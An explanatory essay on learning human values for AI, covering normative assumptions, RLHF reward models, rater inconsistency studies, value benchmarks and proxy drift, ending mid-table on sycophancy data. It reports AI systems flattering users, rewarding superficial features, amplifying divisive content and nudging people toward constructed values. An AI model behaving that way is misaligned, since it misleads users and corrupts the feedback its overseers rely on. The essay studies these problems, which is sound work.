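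In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong explores how we draw this line. If people offer less after a seller insults them and more after a compliment, that looks less like a bias than the effect of the wheel does. If the seller also broadcasts the whole exchange to the world, refusing to reward an insult looks perfectly rational. In each case, something other than the product changes the price, and we judge whether people care about that sort of thing. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is largely a theory of what shouldn't matter.

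Economists make the same sort of decision when they say that the position of the dishes in a canteen should not affect what someone eats. This is usually safe. But a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that someone might enjoy being swayed by random numbers and pay for the experience, as other people pay to ride a roller coaster. We reject this explanation because we know what people are generally like, which we did not learn from the prices alone.

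Observing how a person reasons might reveal values that their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have guessed from his manner that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but calling is rational under either explanation. If we could see that she was calculating from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

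This works if we know which of the processes in her head represents the cards, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a rule for converting a snapshot of it into beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a model would surely help, since we could learn things about Alice from it that we can't learn from her behaviour. But the rule would itself contain normative assumptions, for example that an urge Alice hides from herself counts for less than a plan she could describe.

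The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat people as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this from treating people as having preferences so that we can satisfy them. Any pair in the table will do for prediction, but when we want to satisfy someone's preferences, the pair we choose determines whether we fetch the cigarettes or hide them.

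The choice of planner also decides what counts as manipulation. Suppose a helper shows the smoker a cunning advertisement for cigars and he starts buying them. If the planner is rational in every situation, then he values cigars whenever he has seen the advertisement, and a helper that supplies them is serving him well. If the planner allows for advertisements that overwhelm people's judgement, the helper has overridden his values. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their own behaviour serves their values badly. They admit that this definition has no natural baseline, so a helper that could make the man perfectly rational but leaves him as he is has also overridden his values.

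### Can we just ask?

The regretful smoker's statement that he wishes he could quit does not settle what he values, although most people would take his word for it. A statement is another action, so the complete policy already includes everything he would ever say, and the perverse planner can account for his words as easily as for his purchases.

In Armstrong's example, a person has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. The person says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Without a normative assumption, we cannot conclude that they prefer the sword, because they may just like making those remarks. We can conclude this if we assume that expressions of regret reflect real values. Even then, the person may be perversely irrational. They might want the sword and also want to lie about it, but be so bad at lying that they tell the truth every time.

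Once a normative assumption is in place, observing more behaviour is useful, because Occam's razor can help us choose between explanations. Suppose the person can also act to improve their chances of getting the sword. If they try to get it and are then pleased with it, the obvious explanation is that they want swords and act sensibly. The alternative needs a planner that is sensible when pursuing presents but perverse when talking about them. This explanation is more complicated, and it becomes less plausible as people repeat the experiment in different forms.

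Expressions of regret are only sometimes sincere. If the phone came from a beloved but formal grandmother who is still in the room, we can learn very little from the person's delight. Somebody has to decide when to believe expressions of regret, and once the list of exceptions becomes complicated, it is again hard to tell a value from an error. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument from regret has a similar problem. People can also make a mistake without expressing regret, as the misinformed smoker may do for thirty years.

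Armstrong argues that asking people which of their statements to trust, or training a system on a database of known lies, still relies on what people report. A man may be wrong when he says that he isn't prejudiced, and he may also be wrong when he says that this answer was honest. If other people label his statements, their biases determine how the system interprets his.

Armstrong suggests starting with a few broad categories of emotion and the stories people tell about themselves. People would train an AI system to recognise these, and the system would then use them to interpret a much larger collection of answers. He grants that this still relies on humans answering questions, as all labelled data does, but he thinks it is less likely to go badly wrong than letting the system invent its own categories. That is plausible, but he offers it as a hunch, without experimental support.

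### Building values from a person's own standards

Armstrong then proposed a research programme for constructing a utility function for one person at one time. It starts from small preferences that appear in the person's own thinking, such as "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged". Each compares a few situations in only one respect. His basic normative assumption is that these count as the person's preferences, and he accepts that no fact about nature requires this assumption.

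People have only a few such thoughts at any moment, so the method also uses the thoughts they would have if asked short hypothetical questions. Armstrong excludes long chains of persuasion because people can be talked into almost anything. Machine learning would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, and add them up, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. Preferences about what sort of person to be may need a rule other than simple addition.

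Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, then change the weights. Suppose the regretful smoker's craving has a weight of 6 and his concern for his health a weight of 4. Smoking scores 6 − 4 = 2, so without any adjustment he comes out as preferring to smoke. He also wishes that he did not have the craving. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the craving, smoking scores 3 − 4 = −1, and his constructed values favour quitting. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, smoking scores 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, and they favour smoking. (The weights are invented.)

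Armstrong's method handles Fred's hatred of Steve better than inverse reinforcement learning does, because it treats Fred's wish to hate nobody as a judgement on the hatred instead of as one more desire. It also corrects preferences that depend on factual errors, so it would count the misinformed smoker as wanting to stop. But someone has to decide how much a meta-preference can change a preference's weight, and Armstrong says that some of these choices are arbitrary. He is trying to construct an adequate set of values, and doesn't believe there is an ideal one to discover. He hopes that most reasonable choices would at least avoid disasters, since any method that counted a person's strong wish not to see everybody killed would be unlikely to recommend killing everybody.

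Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, objects that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. If a man's firmest wish about his own values is never to doubt what his father taught him, a method that respected this wish would protect his worst opinions from correction. Dai would worry less if the method were used on somebody like William MacAskill, a moral philosopher. But MacAskill presumably wants to settle his values by doing philosophy, so an AI system that followed his meta-preferences would have to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that.

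Armstrong would give more weight to ordinary preferences when a person's meta-preferences are bad, and would look for ways to discount meta-preferences held both confidently and ignorantly. He expects MacAskill to find the result understandable but a little clumsy, which is what Armstrong means by adequate. The first part of his answer concedes a good deal to Dai, because to discount the son's loyalty to his father's opinions, the designer, rather than the son, has to judge it a bad meta-preference. Dai thinks such paternalism is necessary if some moral views are correct. Armstrong doubts that any are, and his method would give a selfish person a selfish utility function.

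Armstrong expects many people to react badly to a machine that tells them what they truly prefer, even if it is right. He has suggested that if we were confident the constructed values were safe, we might want the system to nudge people subtly towards them. Such nudging would be a serious mistake for anyone who wanted to check the method, because a person's considered rejection of those values is among the best evidence that they are wrong. Nudging would destroy that evidence by making rejections less common.

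### Acting on several candidates at once

Without normative assumptions, a helper can't replace the choice of a single pair with a search for an action that is acceptable under all candidate utility functions. The search fails because the candidates include every utility function and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, its loss under some candidate is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose there are two options, each worth between −1 and 1, so the worst possible loss is 2. A helper that commits to either option may lose the full 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is never more than 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

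We can do much better if we assume that the smoker is not perverse or indifferent. Two sensible explanations of his purchases were that he doesn't mind illness, and that he dreads illness but thinks smoking is harmless. With the values used earlier, a life with cigarettes is worth 10 to him on the first explanation and −10 on the second. We also assume that a conversation about the risks would annoy him, and so is worth −1 to him.

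| What the helper does | If he doesn't mind illness | If he dreads illness |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches cigarettes and says nothing | 10 | −10 |
| Withholds cigarettes | 0 | 0 |
| Tells him the risk, then does as he asks | 9 | −1 |

Saying nothing or withholding the cigarettes may leave him 10 points worse off than the best option would. Telling him the risk never leaves him more than 1 point worse off. The helper can therefore act well without knowing which explanation is true, which is a strong argument for keeping several candidates. But if we also include the perverse version of each explanation, every number in the table changes sign. Telling him could then leave him 9 points worse off, because he would respond to the truth by choosing what is worse for him. Keeping several candidates reduces the harm from choosing wrongly among sensible explanations, but someone must first decide which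 explanations are sensible.

### What the survey method assumes instead

Political scientists who simulate an informed public need two assumptions. The first is that no confounder is missing, so that well-informed and badly informed people with the same recorded characteristics would vote alike if they knew the same things. The second is that a high score on the knowledge test marks the relevant improvement. These assumptions take the place of a model of how each voter turns values into votes. Value learning relies on a model of that kind, called the planner, to separate values from mistakes.

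Each of these assumptions lets the analyst use what people do now to infer what they would want under better conditions, which nobody has observed. An assumption can be badly wrong even when the model built on it fits the data well. The perverse planner model predicts every cigarette a person smokes, and the best-fitting model of the referendum could still have omitted a confounder.

The parallel fails when we ask what further evidence could do.

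| Assumption | Could a large randomised experiment test it? |
|---|---|
| No confounder is missing from the survey | Yes, by informing people chosen at random |
| The knowledge test marks the relevant improvement | Only in part: it can show which facts change votes, but not which changes are improvements |
| The planner predicts behaviour correctly in new situations | Yes |
| The planner classifies the right actions as mistakes | No |

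An unmeasured confounder creates a causal gap, which researchers can close with an experiment that randomly assigns who learns. The experiment may be expensive, and it estimates the effect on a group rather than on Doreen, the retired Conservative. But researchers know what data they lack and how to collect it.

An experiment on smokers would only fill in more of Christiano's table, and the theorem already assumes the complete table. Suppose researchers show photographs of diseased lungs to a random half of a group of smokers, and many of them quit. We would know that the photographs caused this, but not whether they gave people a proper sense of a risk that had been too abstract or frightened them out of something they had good reason to enjoy. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be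 without a further premise.

The survey method has a smaller version of the same problem. No experiment can show that a voter who knows the size of the deficit is better informed in the way that matters than one who knows what it is like to live on benefits. The regression also relies on an unstated planner, because it assumes that well-informed people's votes show what they want. If people who score full marks still vote out of habit or spite, the votes simulated for everyone else will reflect that habit or spite too.

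The survey method corrects only voters' factual beliefs, and almost everybody agrees that it is better to choose with true beliefs than with false ones. People agree much less about whether impatience, loyalty or a liking for cigarettes is a mistake. A value-learning system that corrects those as well needs a more complete theory of human error, and the people it serves have more reason to dispute that theory.

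## Human judgements as a training signal

Companies that build language models mostly train them without a theory of human error. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has shaped chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point out that developers still need human preferences wherever people disagree about what a good answer is.

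### From two answers to a reward

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether two cigarettes a day can hurt him. The model writes two answers. Answer A tells him not to worry, and answer B explains that even light smoking raises the risk of heart disease. A paid rater reads both and picks one. The developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r so that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

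This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. If 70 raters out of 100 pick A, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and fits the language model to the raters' choices.

When a model is trained on human comparisons, a rater's reflective preferences can enter the process only while the rater is comparing answers. The model writes both answers, so the one the rater would want on reflection may not be among them. Fitting the reward model copies the raters' choices, and optimisation amplifies whatever it learned from them, including a preference for flattery. A rater who looks up the medical evidence before choosing expresses something close to an informed preference, while a rater in a hurry who thinks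 light smoking is harmless picks the answer that agrees. The dataset records both choices in the same form and doesn't show which rater checked the evidence.

A rater's choice between answers may also have little to do with what the rater wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that developers usually ask how well an answer follows instructions, or how harmless it is. The rater then applies a standard the developer chose. Similarly, a vegetarian can say which of two roast beef recipes is better without wanting either. Her judgement is still an ordinary preference, but it is about the recipes, not about what she wants to eat.

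Combining many raters' judgements loses more information. Among a hundred raters, seventy might firmly want A and thirty firmly want B, all hundred might lean towards A and pick it seven times in ten, or forty might firmly want A while the other sixty have no view and toss a coin. A gets about 70% of the choices in each case, so the gap in scores is always 0.85, although a model that always gives answer A disappoints thirty people in the first case and nobody in the last.

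The scores need not follow the majority either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but all of them prefer B to C, and only 60 per cent prefer A to C. If all pairs come up equally often, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent, so the reward model scores B higher. B may well be a sensible compromise, but a developer would be wrong to believe that the model has learned what most raters prefer.

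### Is there a preference to record?

Using human judgements as a training signal assumes that the raters have preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have put much more effort into processing raters' choices than into asking what those choices measure. Social scientists have worried about this for sixty years. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same policy question months apart, because they had no opinion but answered anyway.

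Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds and suggest how to detect each.

| Kind of response | What the rater is doing | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a view | Repeat the identical question later, and the answer varies widely | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Reword the question without changing its meaning, and the answer changes | Ask more carefully |
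| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task, or taking a word such as "helpful" in an unintended sense | Look for illogical scores on clear-cut items, and compare how different groups answer the same items | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real attitude | The answer holds over time and across wordings, fits related attitudes and predicts behaviour | Train on it |

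Differences in interpretation are the hardest to catch. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Each will answer consistently, so repeating or rewording the question will not reveal the difference. If the developer mistakes their disagreement for a difference in values and builds a separate model for each rater, the models will differ only because the raters understood the word differently.

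Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency occurs in practice by searching PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100, for near-identical pairs. The same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of these pairs. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the request, reply and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

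These proportions do not show how common each kind is, because the 44 cases all came from people who had been inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases by hand, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an exchange. This helps explain why they counted every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. But some of these raters may have been scoring each reply against the one shown beside it, so their score for a reply to "Hello" could change if it appeared beside a better reply one day and a worse one the next.

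A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning, and found that 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different technical language. Less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

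Filtering out inconsistent raters can change what a model learns to refuse, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it produces better reward models. More consistent raters tend to be more severe, perhaps partly because a rater who scores every request 100 is both perfectly consistent and extremely strict.

Repeating questions is the cheapest check on a rater's consistency, and one suggestion is that repeating even 5 per cent of items would help. But this check makes it hard to distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Someone who picks A seven times in ten will give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.5 for someone tossing a coin. A developer would need about 150 repeated questions per rater to tell these two people apart with any confidence.

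A preference can pass every consistency check without being reflective, because people can be consistently misinformed. For example, a shopper may always buy brand-name aspirin because she believes it works better than the generic. The same checks would make a rater look unreliable if she read the evidence between two sessions and changed her mind for good reasons.

### Who should get the kidney?

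*Moral Change or Noise?*, a study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, shows how serious this problem is. The researchers asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including years of life the transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

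Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. On average, these 404 departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were more consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other than when the facts were evenly divided.

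An inconsistency rate of 20 per cent is worse than it sounds, because it is more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure chance. If someone judged the same case ten times by tossing a coin, one answer would usually come up more often by luck, and on average only about 38 per cent of the tosses would differ from it.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. They sorted people by how steady their answers and their fitted models were. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures were much harder to predict than the 147 who were steady on both. When a separate neural network was trained for each person on pairs of patients, much as a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. Part of that gap is unavoidable,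 because no fixed prediction can match a person who gives different answers to the same question. But this group's errors also tended to grow with time after training, which suggests that some people's way of deciding had changed.

Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and it is unclear whether an AI system should follow their earlier or later answers. Suppose two participants begin by weighing all eight facts and end by looking only at years of life gained. One has concluded that drinking and criminal records should not decide who gets a kidney, while the other is tired of reading. A system should probably follow the first person's later choices and the second person's earlier ones, but their choices may be identical. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when researchers collect them over several sessions, do not show why somebody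 changed. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same obstacle in a complete record of behaviour.

Asking both participants for their reasons would help, although the tired one may invent a respectable reason. A better check would be to let them rest, then show them their early and late answers and ask which they stand by. Response time is a poor substitute for this check, because people who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each case. A developer therefore can't assume that slow answers are reflective.

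The study is limited because its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and two weeks is a short time to reconsider one's morals. Transplant doctors might judge more consistently. But the cases resemble much of what developers ask raters to do, which is to judge strangers' problems quickly and with nothing at stake for themselves.

### The value behind a choice

Even a rater with steady and thoughtful preferences reveals only which answer they prefer, not why. Suppose a woman always chooses doctors who explain treatments at length, and they all happen to be family doctors. If an assistant learns that she wants to understand her treatment, it will find her a surgeon who explains things well when she needs one, but if it learns that she likes family doctors, it will steer her away from surgeons.

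*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested language models on cases like this. Each prompt described a series of choices by an invented user between two AI products. The user always chose the product that combined a particular value with a particular surface feature. For example, one product avoided harming people and adapted to its users, while the other corrected its past errors and behaved the same way with everyone. After 5 to 40 such choices, the surface features switched, so that the product that avoided harm behaved the same way with everyone and the one that corrected its errors adapted to its users. The model had to predict which product the user would choose.

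The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values. Crowdworkers rated possible surface features, such as formal or informal address, so the researchers could keep those people saw as shallow.

In about 105,000 answers, the nine models predicted only 30 per cent of the time that the user would follow the value. Every model scored below 50 per cent. Giving them 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. In a follow-up, telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Their written reasoning often focused on the surface features.

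It would be unfair to call 70 per cent of the answers wrong, because the value and the feature predicted the user's choices equally well in the examples. The user may like adaptive software. The choices don't show that the user cared more about the value, though that is a reasonable assumption. The result under explicit instructions is more worrying, because the models still mostly followed the feature when the task was unambiguous. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models did well when told which value each option expressed, so the models seem to have had trouble working out the value from the choices.

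People might also have struggled with the models' task. In one validation study, participants picked the expected option 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued. That figure shows that the options were clear and does not measure how well people would do the models' task.

The nine models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from April 2025 or earlier. Much more capable systems have since replaced them, so the 30 per cent figure may no longer hold. The benchmark also tests how trained models interpret examples in a prompt, which is different from what RLHF teaches a model during training. But a reward model could make the same kind of mistake. If raters prefer accurate answers, and those answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length.

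### What researchers take values to be

Anyone who wants to replace ratings with something better has to say what the ratings were supposed to measure. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that alignment researchers seldom do. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential works on training models from human feedback, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with aligning AI to values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent and principles in 9 per cent, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values they had in mind. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of raters. (Smart and colleagues also state that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters left the number out. Both figures cannot be right, because there would then have to be about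 126 such papers.)

The sample started from the literature on human feedback, where preferences are common, so the 82 per cent probably overstates their dominance in alignment research as a whole. Two auditors read each paper, and they agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. That is only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed better on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, at 0.47.

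Researchers can improve how they fit reward models without defining values, and many of these papers do useful work of that kind. But if "values" means whatever raters choose, no experiment could show that a model had satisfied the raters but missed their values. Some researchers are careful about this. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues say that their method for training GPT-3 to follow instructions aligned it with a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with human values in general.

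The audit also describes a drift away from human raters altogether. Some researchers consider people too slow, expensive or unreliable and use other language models to make the comparisons. This saves money, but a model that learned to judge from hurried raters may reproduce their mistakes and add some of its own.

### Principles, roles and explicit values

Researchers have proposed several replacements for raw comparisons, and one experiment could test any of them against ratings. Experimenters would choose requests where the ratings favour one answer and the replacement favours the other. They would settle the conditions of reflection in advance, for instance a page of agreed facts, the best arguments on each side and a week to think. A random half of the participants would judge under those conditions, while the other half would judge twice, a week apart. The second group is needed because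 people in the kidney study changed many of their answers without learning anything new. If 20 per cent of the second group switch sides and 24 per cent of the first group do, reflection has had little effect. A replacement captures reflection better than ratings if the people who reflect move towards its answers and the others don't.

Written principles are the best-known replacement for raters' judgements. A developer writes down how the model should behave, and a model then judges answers against the text, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Developers can argue over a sentence for weeks, whereas a rater may spend a minute on a comparison, so principles are more likely to involve some reflection, though by the developers rather than the users. People also endorse general statements without foreseeing what follows from them. Nearly everyone would accept both "respect the user's choices"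 and "protect the user's health", but the two conflict when a man asks for cigarettes.

A fair test of principles would therefore use particular cases, with participants first saying whether they accept a principle, then seeing the answers it produces and the reasons for them. If they keep the principle and come to accept answers they had rated badly, the principle has captured something the ratings missed. If they examine the answers carefully and abandon the principle, the ratings were the better guide. Buyers sometimes choose models without such evidence. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional method had aligned them with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

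*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, so a self-driving car would have different norms from a chatbot. The people affected by a system should negotiate its norms. The paper accepts informed preferences as a partial solution, but not for people whose values change, as Nadia's did. So a general assistant should aim to be a good assistant instead of satisfying one fixed set of preferences. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants, doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, puts the person's values ahead of momentary requests, and refuses to harm others.

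On this view, RLHF already teaches role norms, mislabelled as preferences, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. This describes the raters' work well, but role norms taught this way have all the faults of the ratings. If most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, the model will learn that a harmless assistant may use it. The paper suggests giving more weight to the judgements of people such content would hurt, who are likely to know more about its effects.

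A norm for assistants guides how they treat a smoker without estimating what he would want on reflection. When nobody knows what he would want, the norm would probably be to explain the risk and then respect his decision. To find out whether this is closer to smokers' reflective preferences than the answer raters like, researchers could randomly assign some smokers an assistant that follows the norm and others one trained on ratings. A year later, both groups would see how both assistants behave and say which they would rather have had. Asking each group only about its own assistant would prove little, since people may approve of what they are used to.

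Explicit models of values are the furthest from raw comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions two versions. In one, developers train a separate reward model for each value and weight the models according to context. In the other, called moral graph elicitation, they ask people what their values are. Supporters of the full-stack alignment programme also want AI systems to represent values explicitly, so that the systems can tell lasting values from passing preferences. For the woman choosing a doctor, such a model might record "wants to understand her treatment" and use that to decide which surgeon to suggest.

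This makes the model's guess about the patient easy to read and correct. It may also make the guess too flattering, because people like to name admirable values. She might say she wants to understand her treatment when she actually wants a doctor who is never in a hurry. Researchers could check for this by repeating the design of the Deep Value Benchmark with real people, who can answer questions but can also be wrong about themselves. They would offer her a surgeon who explains everything in five minutes and a family doctor who chats for half an hour but explains nothing. They would record which doctor each model predicts she will prefer, then let her see both before she decides whom to go back to.

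## How a proxy drifts back to ordinary preferences

Suppose a proxy correctly predicts at first that the misinformed smoker would quit if he knew the risks. It can still drift back towards predicting what he wants now. Engineers may remove the difference between the two during testing, or use the proxy to pick options that merely look good. The system may change the smoker until he agrees with it. People who know how the proxy works may also adapt to it.

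### Testing against present choices

Let *o* be how much a person wants something now, and *d* the helper's estimate of how reflection would change that. The helper's proxy is

*o* + λ*d*

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the helper relies on its estimate. Engineers then test the proxy against what people currently choose or approve, which is *o*. If every correction is 4 points up or down, the average squared error is 16 when λ is 1, 4 when λ is 0.5, and 0 when λ is 0. Engineers who set λ by this test will remove the correction completely, even if it was right. Real models seldom have such a visible dial, but anything that makes a model depart from present choices costs it accuracy on a test of this kind. The referendum models showed the same pattern, since the one that fitted reported votes best had the smallest information effect.

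Engineers use such tests because present choices are easy to count. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that social media platforms want to keep users entertained, but that this aim is too broad to settle which post to show someone at a given moment. Clicks are specific enough to settle it. Similarly, according to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), Netflix first ran a prize competition to predict users' ratings of DVDs, but found their behaviour more useful for its business and switched to engagement and later retention. A star rating is an ordinary preference too, but it lets someone report that they regret finishing a film.

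Clicks can even increase when a system fails its users. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment that compared clicks with people's ratings and found "negative engagement", where people clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for. A system that engineers validated on clicks would therefore make things harder to find.

A better test, like the one suggested for alternatives to ratings, focuses on cases where the proxy's prediction differs from the person's present choice, and checks whether informing people moves them towards the prediction. A proxy with λ at 0 cannot pass it, because its predictions always match present choices. The test also protects the woman who smokes despite knowing the risks, because her refusal to quit counts against a proxy that predicts she would.

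### Choosing the highest score

A proxy that passes its tests can still drift when someone uses it to make choices. Suppose an option's score is its reflective value plus its immediate appeal, which is whatever attracts the person now but would not survive reflection. The two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 for reflective value and 2 for appeal. A helper picks an option that scores 5.

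When two independent normal quantities add up to a known total, each one's expected share is proportional to its variance. The variances here are 1 and 4, so

expected reflective value = 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1

expected appeal = 5 × 4/(1 + 4) = 4

The helper has done better than chance, since the average option has a reflective value of 0. But most of the score is appeal, and about one in eight options that score 5 have a below-average reflective value. Searching more options widens the gap between score and reflective value. The best of 10 options scores about 3.4 on average, of which 0.7 is reflective value. The best of 1,000 scores about 7.2, of which 1.4 is reflective value and 5.8 is appeal.

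If appeal has standard deviation σ and its correlation with reflective value is ρ, an option with score *s* has an expected reflective value of

*s* × (1 + ρσ) / (1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

For a score of 5, this gives:

| Standard deviation of appeal | Correlation with reflective value | Expected reflective value | Expected appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
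| 2 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 6.7 |

Smaller errors help, though the table exaggerates how much, because a score of 5 is much rarer when appeal varies less. For options as rare as a 5 is in the first row, the expected reflective values in the first three rows are 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0. A negative correlation between appeal and reflective value can do more damage. At −0.5 the score carries no information about reflective value, and below that a higher score predicts lower reflective value. Cigarettes and slot machines may well be examples. Assuming that appeal is normally distributed is also optimistic. If appeal is occasionally enormous, the highest scores carry almost no information about reflective value.

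The helper can discount each score according to how much error it probably contains. An option that scores 5 where appeal has a standard deviation of 2 has an expected reflective value of 1. An option that scores 2 where the standard deviation is 0.5 is a better choice, because its expected reflective value is 1.6. The helper can also measure the winners again using a method whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Options that scored 5 would then score 1 on average, which would make the exaggeration obvious.

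### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this kind of selection on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-predicting algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

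The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological set (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall (by 0.06), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, selecting for engagement gave people less of what they said they wanted, as in the bottom row of the table.

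Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted, out of the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The pool was tiny, and half of it had been selected for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side for users to choose. By contrast, a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial and religious groups.

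A stated preference is more deliberate than a click, but it is still an ordinary preference. A reader might want fewer tweets from the other party and also believe, on reflection, that she ought to see some. The survey did not ask about such beliefs. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closer by comparing what X, formerly Twitter, promoted to 715 American users with the basic values those users said they held. Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to tensions within engagement, which suggests that predicting engagement more accurately would not remove it.

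### Flattery

Flattery gives a chatbot's answer immediate appeal without making it more useful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, and a common explanation for sycophancy is that human raters reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three large sets of ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

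| Source of the ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to an open website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
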